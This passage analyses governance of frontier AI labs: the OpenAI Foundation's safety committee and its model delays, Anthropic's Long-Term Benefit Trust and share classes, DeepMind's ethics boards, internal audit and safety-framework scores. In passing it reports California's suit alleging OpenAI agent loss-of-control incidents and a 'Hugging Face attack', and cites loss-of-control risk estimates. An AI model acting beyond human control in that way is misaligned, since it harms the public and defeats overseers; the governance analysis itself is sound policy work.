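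The restructuring ended two protections that had set OpenAI apart: the cap on investors' profits and the charity's right to govern AGI once OpenAI builds it. Under the old terms, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI, so the charity could have kept AGI off the market. To do that now, the Foundation has to rely on the SSC and its own power over directors.

### How the committee has used its powers

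The best evidence that the SSC does more than receive reports is Kolter's testimony in May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI. Not For Private Gain quotes him as saying that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said it had caused other delays by asking for more data before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back.

Kolter's testimony is meaningful because he was under oath and described actual delays. But he chairs the committee, and OpenAI has not explained which models were late or what worried the committee. The lack of resistance could mean that executives accept the committee's authority, or that the delays were short and did OpenAI little harm. A long delay to a major product that executives and investors wanted to release would be a harder test of that authority.

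Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the SSC on 9 September 2026. He had led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later advised the US government on testing AI models. The Foundation said he would be a non-voting observer on the company's board and, in his government job, would recuse himself from OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. Christiano put the risk of losing control of AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, figures he called subjective. He wrote that joining was not an endorsement of OpenAI's safety practices, and that people should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

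His appointment gives the committee another expert who has no seat on the company's board. OpenAI listed four committee members in 2025. If all four still serve, the committee now has five members, two of whom serve only on the Foundation's board. The three who serve on both boards could still outvote them.

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, the week before Christiano joined. The committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases models such as Astra, according to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), which relays reporting by TechCrunch. That authority alone does not show whether the committee voted on Astra or, if it did, what it considered.

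OpenAI had planned to add safeguards for "Critical" models to its Preparedness Framework before any model reached that level, but it had not finished the update when it gave Astra that rating. It did add protections, including isolated testing and more monitoring, but Not For Private Gain objected that the company was improvising them when they were already needed. The committee's power to go beyond the framework matters most in this situation, because the framework gave it little to check compliance against.

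The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had promised to publish risk assessments, including for loss of control, but had not done so for Astra (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Without such an assessment, it is hard for outsiders to judge whether the decision served the mission.

OpenAI made the opposite choice about the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it cited in November 2026 as an example of a model it was holding back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. It added that its decisions at each stage "may be" reviewed by an internal Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the SSC. This wording leaves unclear whether the SSC ordered the delay, agreed to it or heard about it afterwards. If executives held the model back themselves, the delay is good evidence of their caution but little evidence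 of whether the SSC could have made them do it.

### Staff, overlap and scope

Critics doubt that a few part-time directors can oversee a company of OpenAI's size. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although it had hired people to make grants. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "does AI research and ensures safety" and that the Foundation was a grantmaking organisation. His answer is reasonable if he only meant that the company employs the safety researchers, but someone still has to check their work for the Foundation, and the committee's members have other jobs.

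The memorandum requires the company to give the Foundation reasonable access to staff and other resources without charge, and if the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The Foundation may not have used this right, but its board could do so if the committee lacks help. Borrowed employees would still depend on the company for their careers, so the Foundation might do better to hire its own.

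The overlap between the boards worries critics more. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because nothing showed it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter's later testimony about delays weakens that claim, at least on safety. But nine people still sit on both boards, and they must put the mission first as directors of the Foundation while balancing it against returns as directors of the company on decisions outside safety and security. Removing a company director takes a majority of the Foundation's board, so Kolter and Christiano would need at least four of these nine to join them.

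Some directors also have outside business interests. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the agreements, lists a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Altman and fellow director Adam D'Angelo held shares. Taylor runs Sierra, a business partner of OpenAI. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined the board in July 2026, run companies that are OpenAI customers. These interests don't prove that anyone made a bad decision, but a personal interest is one of the few things that can deprive directors of the business judgment rule's protection.

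The Foundation has a financial reason to prefer speed, because it will receive additional shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this could influence the SSC, although the money would go to charity, not to the committee's members.

Overlap has a practical benefit, because people who attend the company's board meetings hear more than outsiders would. In 2023 OpenAI's directors complained that executives had not kept them informed. The agreements are meant to keep this benefit while giving the committee a chair who has no duty to the company's stockholders. More members like Kolter, who can observe everything but have only one duty, would give the board most of the same information with less conflict of interest.

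The agreements do not define "safety and security". A decision to release a model clearly qualifies, since the memorandum refers to model development and deployment. A contract with the Pentagon or a campaign against a safety law might not. The mission-only rule covers everything the committee decides, so its effect depends on which matters go to the committee. A board resolution from September 2024 and the contract between the Foundation and the company set those limits, but neither has been published. California was to receive the contract, so its attorney general may know what the limits are.

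OpenAI has mostly defended its structure in general terms. Before the agreements, OpenAI (2025) wrote to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, that it was complying with its legal obligations and that a fair account of the facts refuted its critics' arguments. When Christiano joined, Taylor said his technical judgment would strengthen the committee's oversight.

Both attorneys general also defended the agreements. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) says the state won concessions to protect charitable assets and prioritise safety. Jennings promised to hold OpenAI to its responsibilities. Their defence is fair when the agreements are compared with OpenAI's first proposal, which would have left the charity with no control, but it is weaker on staffing and scope, where the agreements leave most of the detail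 to OpenAI.

### Musk's attempt to enforce the mission

Musk gave OpenAI tens of millions of dollars in its early years. He claimed in his suit that he had given the money for a charitable purpose and that Altman, Brockman and OpenAI had betrayed that purpose by building a business for private gain, with Microsoft's help. He asked the court to treat the mission as a condition of his gifts. The jury rejected his suit in 2026.

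Charity donors generally face this difficulty. Once someone has made a gift, the charity owns it, and American law normally leaves enforcement to an attorney general unless the donor reserved rights or attached clear terms. This makes sense, because a charity with thousands of donors could not function if each could sue over its strategy. Musk also owned a competing AI company, so a victory would have let someone who benefited from OpenAI's setbacks enforce its mission. Everyone else the mission is meant to benefit had even less standing than he did.

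The verdict ended one donor's claims but did not decide whether the Foundation's directors are honouring the 2025 agreements. The trial gave outsiders sworn evidence they would not otherwise have had, including Kolter's account of the delays. During the trial, a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups used that evidence to ask Bonta to reopen his agreement, according to Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026).

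### California's suit

On 16 November 2026, Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes him blaming a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the Foundation and the company as defendants. It also quotes Christiano's warning about catastrophic loss of control, without naming him.

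Bonta supervises charities in California and has a signed memorandum about OpenAI's mission, which lets him take disputes to a San Francisco court. Yet the complaint cites the state's laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance, which also apply to companies without a mission. One likely reason is that these claims are easier to prove, because the state can argue that OpenAI misled people and endangered the public without showing what any director knew or intended. A claim for breach of the mission would have to overcome the business judgment rule and the secrecy around the SSC. Bonta could still bring one, since the memorandum reserves all his rights.

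The memorandum also entitles his office to quarterly meetings with the company's senior staff and timely information about its operations. The complaint alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public material and refused to give details of all its loss-of-control incidents. The state has yet to prove these allegations. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told the news agency AFP that the company had acted thoroughly and openly, and that the suit singled it out for a problem that all the major laboratories face, according to tv3.lt's *DI agentų veikla atsidūrė teisme*.

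California is asking for civil penalties as well as an injunction. Any penalty the Foundation paid would come out of charitable assets, which Bonta's office is supposed to protect. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would avoid that problem and would bind the company whether or not its directors thought the mission required the change.

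## Independence: Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the company they oversee. At Anthropic, by contrast, the five trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) elect some of the company's directors. Anthropic's seven founders, who had all worked at OpenAI, intended the trustees to be independent of both managers and investors.

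An overseer is independent if it meets four conditions:

- It has no financial stake in the organisation.
- Someone other than the people it oversees appoints it.
- It can get information without relying on what those people choose to report.
- Those people cannot take its powers away.

Meeting one condition does not make up for missing another. A retired judge who owns no shares in a company has no financial reason to treat it leniently, but she is hardly independent if the chief executive can dismiss her. An independent overseer may also be a poor judge of AI risk, which is a separate problem.

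### The trust's seats, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic set up the trust in 2023. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company created a new class of stock, Class T, at the close of a funding round, and only the trust could hold it. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, explains that these shares let the trustees elect a growing number of directors. At the end of 2023 the trust elected one of five directors, and Anthropic expected it to elect three eventually.

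Soon after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, Anthropic's investors and clients wanted to know whether the same could happen there. According to TIME, Brian Israel, then the company's general counsel, told them it could not. In TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, a spokesperson said the trust could not remove the chief executive, the president or any other employee, even once it had chosen most of the board. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told the same outlet that she could see such a dismissal happening at Anthropic too. Hadfield's answer was better, because directors can dismiss a chief executive and a majority elected by the trust would not need anyone else's votes.

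By October 2026 the board had seven seats. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, examined the certificate of incorporation that Anthropic had amended a few weeks earlier. Stockholders elected three directors: Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president; and Yasmin Razavi, who represented holders of preferred shares. The trust elected the other four, but one of its seats had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. By leaving it empty for months, the trustees gave up their majority. The remaining six directors could split three to three, and the certificate let Dario Amodei, as chief executive, break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest.

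Anthropic's S-1, published on 26 October, describes all four of the trust's seats as Class T seats, so the company can say that the trust elects a majority of the board. But the trust fills only three of them on its own, according to an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News. The trust also nominates the seventh director, but it cannot appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control.

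Harvard law professor Jesse Fried described the trust's authority as "watered down" in The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026). That is a fair description if the trust could fill all four seats freely before the listing. The trustees probably agreed to the change, because Delaware law normally gives a class of shares a vote on amendments that harm its rights. However, the trust seems to be a party to an unpublished voting agreement. As loops points out, that agreement may already have bound the trust to choose directors in certain ways, in which case the S-1 may have disclosed a limit that already existed.

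### Five classes of shares

Stockholders elect the three remaining directors, and their voting power depends on which class of shares they hold. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes most of the share classes, and NDTV Profit describes the class for employees.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share in profits and value |
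|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total on general matters | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | On limited matters | No |
| F (one share) | Founder LLC, a company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
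| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | To elect and remove Class T directors | No |

Anthropic priced its Class A shares at $83 each for its listing on 19 November, according to WBUR's *Anthropic begins trading on the Nasdaq* (2026). It also put Class N shares representing about 5% of the company into a Public Benefit Fund that is separate from the trust.

Four of the seven founders must normally agree on how to direct the Class F share, so Dario Amodei cannot do it alone. If most founders can't agree, it generally follows the Class A holders' vote. Some decisions need more than a simple majority of the founders, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, a summary of the final prospectus. The weight of the Class F share adjusts automatically, so issuing new stock cannot dilute it.

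Each founder also votes their own Class A shares, which carry about 1.6% of the total voting power. If all seven voted the same way, they would have about 61% of the votes. They have pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity, but a founder could give away 98% and still have a say over the Class F share.

The founders' special vote can end. If fewer than three eligible founders remain in Founder LLC for 90 consecutive days, a further 450-day period begins, after which Anthropic takes back the Class F share without paying for it. Holders of Class A shares would then elect the three directors who are not Class T directors. The board would also switch to staggered three-year terms, with about a third of the seats up for election at a time, according to KSL. This makes it hard for a hostile buyer to replace the board quickly. The trust would keep its seats, so it may become more powerful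 once the founders have left.

### Who wins a vote of seven directors

The founders' votes can decide every contested election for the three stockholder seats. If the directors in those seats side with the founders, and the three directors whom the trust alone elects side with the trustees, the seventh director casts the deciding vote.

| Seventh seat | Votes on the trust's side | Votes on the founders' side | Result |
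|---|---|---|---|
| The director agrees with the trust | 4 | 3 | The trust's side wins |
| The director agrees with the founders | 3 | 4 | The founders' side wins |
| Empty | 3 | 3 | A tie |

Real votes may not divide this neatly, because directors have to use their own judgment, whoever elects them. One of the trust's three directors might agree with the founders that a model is safe. The trustees could replace that director without anyone's consent, but probably not before the company had released the model.

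The trustees have less power over the seventh director. Even if that director regularly sides with the founders, the trustees cannot remove them unless the nominating committee agrees. The founders' allies on the committee seem able to refuse the trust's candidate but not to nominate their own. Either side can therefore block a replacement, and a long disagreement benefits whichever side the current director supports.

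If the seat is empty, the board can split three to three, and a tied motion normally fails. If executives have already decided to release a model, a tied vote to stop them lets the release go ahead. If the company's rules require the board to approve the release first, a tie blocks it. A rule requiring board approval would therefore give a cautious trust more power to stop a release than a right to object would.

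It is uncertain whether the chief executive can still break ties. The Associated Press report describes the seventh director as the potential tie-breaker and does not mention the chief executive's casting vote. If he kept that vote after the listing, the founders' side would win most ties. Dario Amodei presumably could not use it in a vote on his own dismissal, because of the conflict of interest, but a tied motion would normally fail anyway.

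Nasdaq normally requires listed companies to have independent directors choose board candidates, but it exempts a "controlled company", in which one holder controls the election of directors. KSL reports that Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board, and that it used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, one of its founders, on the nominating committee. The trust's formal control of the board thus helped give her a say over the seat that control depends on.

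### Financial stake

The trust comes closest to full independence financially. Its share pays nothing, and the trustees cannot sell it. According to the S-1, the arrangements are meant to minimise the trust's and the trustees' exposure to Anthropic's financial performance. By comparison, each founder owns Class A shares worth about $20 billion at the offering price.

However, directors make decisions about models, and those the trust elects may own shares. Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix and Anthropic's lead independent director, held 9,410 stock units, worth about $780,000 at the offering price, according to Financial Express. A donor-advised fund he set up had also expressed interest in buying up to $300 million of stock. Money in such a fund is already committed to charity, so he would not gain personally, although he may still want the fund to do well. Financial Express also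 lists a proposed $3 million purchase by Chris Liddell, another director elected by the trust. Share ownership, which companies often encourage so that directors care about the business, gives these directors a small reason to prefer the profitable choice.

Trustees may also hope for a job at Anthropic. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, left the trust in August 2026 to become the company's first chief global affairs officer. There is no sign that the prospect affected his work as a trustee. Still, other trustees now know that they could move to a senior post at the company, and that they might lose the chance if they annoy its executives. A waiting period of a year or two between the roles would reduce this problem.

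### Appointment

Anthropic's board chose the first trustees in 2023. Since then the trustees have elected their own successors, and each serves a one-year term. In principle, this meets the condition that those being overseen should not appoint their overseers. But loops notes that the trust agreement is not public and may contain further rules for selecting trustees.

A body that chooses its own members is independent of management but answers to few people outside it. One-year terms let the trustees replace an inactive colleague quickly. They also let a majority get rid of a trustee who keeps disagreeing with it, so a lone trustee who is very worried about a model has little protection.

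At the time of the listing, the trust had four known members and one vacancy:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative.
- Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank.
- Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, joined in the summer of 2026.
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the US government on defence and technology, joined in October.

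None of the four trustees made a career in AI safety. Paul Christiano, who did, was a trustee in 2023 and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Mowshowitz says the trust looks like a good governance body, not an AI safety body. Not having that background could make the trustees more dependent on Anthropic's own researchers to explain what a test result means. They could reduce that dependence by giving the empty seat to someone who can question the researchers on technical details.

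### Access to information

Before the listing, the certificate required Anthropic to give the trustees advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the company's shares. The trustees also advise executives on major decisions, so they presumably hear about at least some of these early.

The trust's directors are another source. According to loops, the trust fills the seats of both members of the board's safety and risk committee, Liddell and Vas Narasimhan. The trustees therefore chose the two directors most specifically responsible for safety, although those two also rely on what the company's staff tell them.

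Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), provides for written reports on catastrophic risk. According to Conservative Free Press' *Trillion-Dollar Gamble on AI Doom*, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, give these reports final approval. The board and the trust then receive the approved reports and the reviewers' comments. The comments may be especially useful because they could show the trustees where staff disagreed. However, the trustees might not see a report until executives have accepted its conclusions.

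All of this information comes from the company that the trustees are supposed to check. Anthropic has agreed to host outside evaluators. If those evaluators could report directly to the trust, the trustees would have a source that executives do not control. Without one, the trustees could be as poorly informed as OpenAI's directors said they were in 2023.

A right to notice is also weaker than it may sound. A Wall Street Journal article, published in German by Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), described the trust as able to block important decisions. Libnanews, working from the later prospectus, describes a narrower role of appointing directors and giving advice. Both may be right if the trustees block decisions through the directors they appoint. But stopping the sale of a powerful model this way would take four votes, and the trustees can fill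 only three seats without the founders' help.

### Can the founders take the trust's powers away?

The trust's main weakness is that other stockholders may be able to override it. In early October, loops found nothing in the certificate that would let them do so. Converting the trust's share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent and large majorities of several classes of stock. loops therefore presumed that the unpublished trust agreement let a large majority of stockholders dissolve the trust.

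If Mowshowitz is right that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, the trust is fairly safe from outside investors but much less safe from the people whose decisions it is meant to check. The founders would need employees' support, which might be hard to win if the trustees made a strong case publicly. But many employees own shares or options, and a long delay to a major model could cost them money.

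If the trust's directors and the seventh director voted to dismiss Dario Amodei over a safety decision, Anthropic's employees could threaten to leave, as OpenAI's staff did to reverse Altman's dismissal. Unlike OpenAI's staff, who had no vote on the dismissal, they could also join the founders in voting to overrule the trust. Having this vote may be an improvement, since it has known rules, unlike a threat to destroy the company. But the trust would still need substantial support inside Anthropic to win a serious dispute.

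There are good reasons to have a way to end the trust. Its trustees choose one another, so a reckless or incompetent group could otherwise control much of a very large company indefinitely. According to the S-1, the option to end the trust is meant to preserve flexibility if circumstances change. If the Class T share passed to someone not bound by Anthropic's mission, directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions. However, an independent court or regulator could also remove bad trustees, without giving that power to the people the trustees oversee.

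Critics complain that the trust is too weak and too secret. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Associated Press that the trustees cannot determine everyday decisions. If they disagree with their directors, he said, they must go to the trouble of removing them, and "they may not be able to remove a majority." loops wants Anthropic to publish the trust agreement and the voting agreement, because the public has an interest in knowing who governs increasingly capable models.

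Anthropic has mostly replied by describing what the trust is for. When it appointed Bernanke, Anthropic called the trust a check on how the company develops and deploys AI. The spokesperson's earlier point that trustees cannot fire anyone was meant to reassure customers after the events at OpenAI, but it also supports the complaint that the trust is weak. Anthropic would find it hard to promise investors that the trust will never cause a crisis while promising the public that it can stop a dangerous project.

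The S-1 answered some of the critics' questions by setting out who controls each class of shares, what happens when the founders leave and which of the trust's seats depends on a committee's consent. On the whole, these details support the complaint that the trust is weak. While most of the founders remain, the trust can influence the board and make a bad decision harder, but it probably cannot win a long dispute with them.

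### The February 2026 policy revision

In February 2026 Anthropic issued version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The new version dropped the company's earlier commitment to pause development unilaterally if its safeguards were inadequate, and recast some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry. Investors had an obvious interest in Anthropic being able to keep developing its models, so this was the kind of decision the company had created the trust for.

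Under the previous version of the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes, and the board had to approve them in consultation with the trust. The trustees could therefore give their opinion but had no veto. If the board had gone ahead over their objections, their only formal remedy would have been to replace the directors they had elected.

Anthropic published the new policy and its reasons. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reports that Jared Kaplan, a founder and the chief science officer, told TIME that it no longer made sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". He and the company argue that if one developer pauses, those with the weakest protections may take the lead. GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, largely agreed. It found that Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguard, and considered an honest policy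 better than a promise the company would not keep. But it warned that the change could weaken commitments elsewhere, because other developers had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's.

A public-spirited trustee could have accepted Kaplan's argument, so the revision does not show that the trust failed. But the public record does not make clear what the trustees advised or how each director voted. The trustees may have pressed for changes and got them, agreed with the whole revision, or objected and lost. Anthropic could let outsiders tell which happened by publishing the trustees' advice on each revision, after a delay if it contained commercial secrets.

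## Advice and authority: ethics boards, safety committees and observers

When Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust had a right to give advice, but nobody had to follow it.

AGI organisations have set up many bodies to advise on safety and a few with powers beyond advice. The table is ordered from the weakest to the strongest.

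| Body | What it can do | What can happen despite its objection | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside adviser or council | Give an opinion on whatever the company sends it | Executives can ignore the opinion or not ask for one | Google's external council of 2019 |
| Non-voting observer | Attend board meetings and hear what directors hear | Directors can vote as they like | Zico Kolter at board meetings of OpenAI's company |
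| Internal review group | Examine test results and recommend a decision | Executives can decide differently | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group |
| Committee with a veto | Stop a release | Nothing, unless someone can overrule or replace the committee | The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee |

An observer often knows more than an outside adviser, who sees only what executives decide to send. If a chief executive tells the board that a launch will happen a month earlier than planned, the observer hears it at the same meeting and may be able to ask which tests the company will cut short, but can't vote against the launch.

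Internal review groups get their influence from their place in the process. At OpenAI, staff describe a model's capabilities and planned safeguards in reports to the Safety Advisory Group, which judges the remaining risk and recommends what to do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gives OpenAI 90% for this arrangement, but also quotes a clause that lets OpenAI's leaders decide without the group. The group therefore can't prevent a reckless release, though it can make one awkward.

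Executives can release a model over an adviser's objection without convincing anyone, but if a committee can veto the release, they must persuade it first.

### DeepMind's ethics board and its successors

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI company, in 2014 for a reported $400 million to $650 million, and the deal included a promise of an ethics board. Mustafa Suleyman, one of DeepMind's founders, was the most eager of its leaders to press Google for one, according to a *Book review* of Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a biography of his co-founder Demis Hassabis. Google set up the board, but neither company would reveal who sat on it.

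This secrecy limited what the board could do. Its members could warn executives in private, but a member who wanted to resign in protest would first have had to tell the public that they were a member. Outsiders could not find out whether the board had ever examined a project.

DeepMind's senior managers also wanted something stronger than advice, and spent years negotiating for an independent legal structure like a nonprofit's. They thought a single company should not control AI as powerful as the kind they were researching. Google ended the talks, according to Fudzilla's *Google calls off Deepmind talks* (2021), which presumed that Google wanted to keep control of the technology. That guess is plausible, since Google's parent company, Alphabet, had put billions of dollars into AI.

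DeepMind's founders had more bargaining power before the sale to Google, when they could have refused to sell without a legal guarantee of autonomy. After the sale, DeepMind's managers could ask for autonomy but had no formal power to take it. They could have threatened to leave, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023, but Google would have kept the code and the computers.

The review bodies that DeepMind has described since then are internal. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier report in *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) that DeepMind's Institutional Review Committee oversaw the company's human rights policy and played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Their source for AlphaFold is an article by DeepMind staff, which is better evidence that the committee took part than that it would have prevailed in a disagreement with the company.

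Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's safety framework for its most capable models named three bodies: the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. It joined the names with "and/or", so readers could not tell which body would act. Stelling and colleagues found that version 3.0 refers only to an "appropriate governance function". The councils may be doing the same work as before, but the company can now give that work to another group without changing its published rules.

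In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become the unit's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist (Axios, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*, 2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the chief technology officer, now runs the unit and reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (Axios, *Google's AI leadership shuffle*, 2026). Several engineers told Fortune they feared the old barrier between DeepMind and its parent was breaking down (*Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis*, 2026). One engineer said the company had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time (Fortune, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout lead to the unraveling*, 2026).

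Google disputes that power is moving from London to its Californian headquarters, and says DeepMind keeps separate leadership and research autonomy. Both sides could be right, because a laboratory can choose its own research while its parent decides what to release and to whom.

An adviser may have little influence even with access to senior leaders. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, a former employee describes sending Hassabis a proposal before Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI. Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, but the employee says nobody dealt with it before Google signed the deal in April 2026. Senior managers had insisted that Google would not sign. The account comes from one person, who lost the argument but thinks the warnings may have made the Pentagon more hesitant. Nothing in the account suggests that anyone had to respond to the proposal before Google signed.

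### Google's external council

In 2019 Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council with eight members. The council planned to meet four times a year and publish a report summarising its discussions. Employees petitioned for the removal of two controversial members. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, resigned on Twitter in protest at how Google had set up the council. Google closed the council a week after announcing it.

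The council ended before it could advise on anything, so we can't infer from its failure whether Google would have followed its advice. Its collapse shows how much damage a bad first round of appointments can do. Schuett and colleagues suggest that companies should often leave these appointments to a special committee with enough time and expertise, as Meta did for its Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram.

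Google's employees had no vote on the council but helped to end it in a week, while DeepMind's managers negotiated for years for legal independence and did not get it. One likely reason is that Google had little to lose by closing an embarrassing council, whereas making DeepMind independent would have meant losing control of a technology Google considered essential.

### Designing an ethics board

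Schuett and colleagues define an ethics board as a collective body intended to promote an organisation's ethical behaviour. They divide its design into five choices: its responsibilities, legal structure, membership, way of making decisions and resources.

An ethics board could advise directors on strategy, review individual releases, help assess risks or check the company's overall risk management. It could also interpret the company's ethical principles or give whistleblowers someone to approach. Schuett and colleagues consider release decisions one of the most important points for the board to intervene, because the company can still find a flaw and stop the release. But an extra reviewer can make things worse. The safety team may test less carefully if it expects the ethics board to catch mistakes, and a part-time board may only be able to check the results quickly.

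The main choice of legal structure is between a board inside the company and a separate organisation. Members of an internal board hear more and understand the company better, but managers can disband the board or damage its members' careers. Meta chose an external structure for its Oversight Board. It funds a purpose trust several years in advance, and the trust funds another company that contracts with the board's members. Meta therefore can't easily cut off the money after a decision it dislikes, although it appoints the trustees.

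Members of an ethics board need protection from being dismissed for what they decide, and they need time. Axon, which makes Tasers, paid its ethics board members $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting they attended. The board had only two official meetings a year, with informal contact in between. This schedule may be enough for commenting on general policy, but not for examining a model whose test results arrive a week before its launch.

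Voting rules can decide whether a board can act. Suppose seven members of a ten-person board attend an emergency meeting about a release. Objecting takes four votes if the rules require a majority of those present, but six if they require a majority of all members, in which case two of the seven can block an objection. A board that can meet only when the company asks it to may not get the chance to vote.

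A contract can make an external board's decisions binding, but the company can still break the contract and pay the penalty. If ignoring the board cost $50 million and delaying a model cost $200 million, a company that cared only about money would release the model. In 2023 Schuett and colleagues knew of only one ethics board with binding powers, Meta's Oversight Board. Those powers cover posts, not AI models.

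The last choice is what money and information the ethics board gets. A company can mislead its board without lying, by sending documents late or hiding an important finding on page 300. Schuett and colleagues advise boards to compare several sources, including employees they trust. They expect the most objective information to come from outside reviewers and the company's internal auditors.

### Internal audit and the three lines of defence

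Internal auditors are employees who check whether a company's controls work and who are independent of the people running those controls. In banking and other industries with serious risks, companies often combine them with two other groups in a system called the three lines of defence:

- Decision-makers build and release the product, and are responsible for its risks.
- Risk staff advise the decision-makers and challenge them.
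- Internal auditors check whether both groups are doing their jobs, and report to the board of directors.

Imagine that a company's chief risk officer objects to releasing a model because the testers had only two days to test it. The executives release it anyway, and nothing goes wrong. A year later an auditor reads the records of ten releases and finds that the risk officer objected to six of them and the executives overruled every objection. Each decision may have looked reasonable at the time, but the directors now know that the company's system for challenging releases isn't working.

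Part-time directors who depend on executives for information need an independent ally inside the company, and Schuett and colleagues think internal audit can be that ally. An ethics board that reviews risk management adds little at a company with good auditors but could add a lot at one without any, provided that its members have the time and the unusual mix of skills the work requires.

The system depends on separating those who make decisions from those who challenge them, because someone who has approved a release is badly placed to question it afterwards. Under Anthropic's policy in force in 2025, the Responsible Scaling Officer approved training and deployment decisions and also oversaw how the company carried out the policy. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether this officer was supposed to make decisions or challenge them.

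Audits can also be too narrow. Anthropic committed to an outside review about once a year, but only of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Such a reviewer could confirm that the company ran every required test without checking whether the tests could detect the danger.

Fan and Nguyen want the law to require a board safety committee. This would be stronger than an ethics board, because its members would be directors with votes and fiduciary duties. Fan and Nguyen propose it to solve the problems that led OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to invent their own governance structures, which the two consider full of conflicts of interest. But the proposal is for AI start-ups, so it might not apply to Google DeepMind or Meta. The rest of the board could also outvote the committee unless the law gave it powers of its own.

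### What experts support and what companies promise

Experts had shown broad support for stronger checks by 2023. For *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance*, Schuett and colleagues sent a survey to 92 specialists from AGI companies, universities and civil society, and 51 replied. The survey had 50 statements about what AGI companies should do. 98% of respondents agreed somewhat or strongly with several of them, including those calling for risk assessments before deployment and model audits by third parties. The researchers chose whom to invite, so the results describe opinion among people already close to the subject. Respondents could also agree that companies should do more without committing to do anything themselves.

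Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria, which included many of the practices from that survey. Scores range from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment. The governance criteria cover decision-making, advice and challenge, audit, board oversight, risk culture and transparency. The table gives each company's overall governance score and its scores on two of the criteria.

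| Company | Governance overall | Internal audit | Board risk committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 25% | 25% |
| G42 | 38% | 25% | 10% or less |
| OpenAI | 35% | 0% | 90% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 50% | 10% or less |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 0% | 10% or less |
| Amazon | 21% | 0% | 10% or less |
| Naver | 18% | 0% | 90% |
| xAI | 16% | 10% | 10% or less |
| Meta | 15% | 0% | 10% or less |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 10% | 10% or less |
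| Magic | 10% | 0% | 10% or less |
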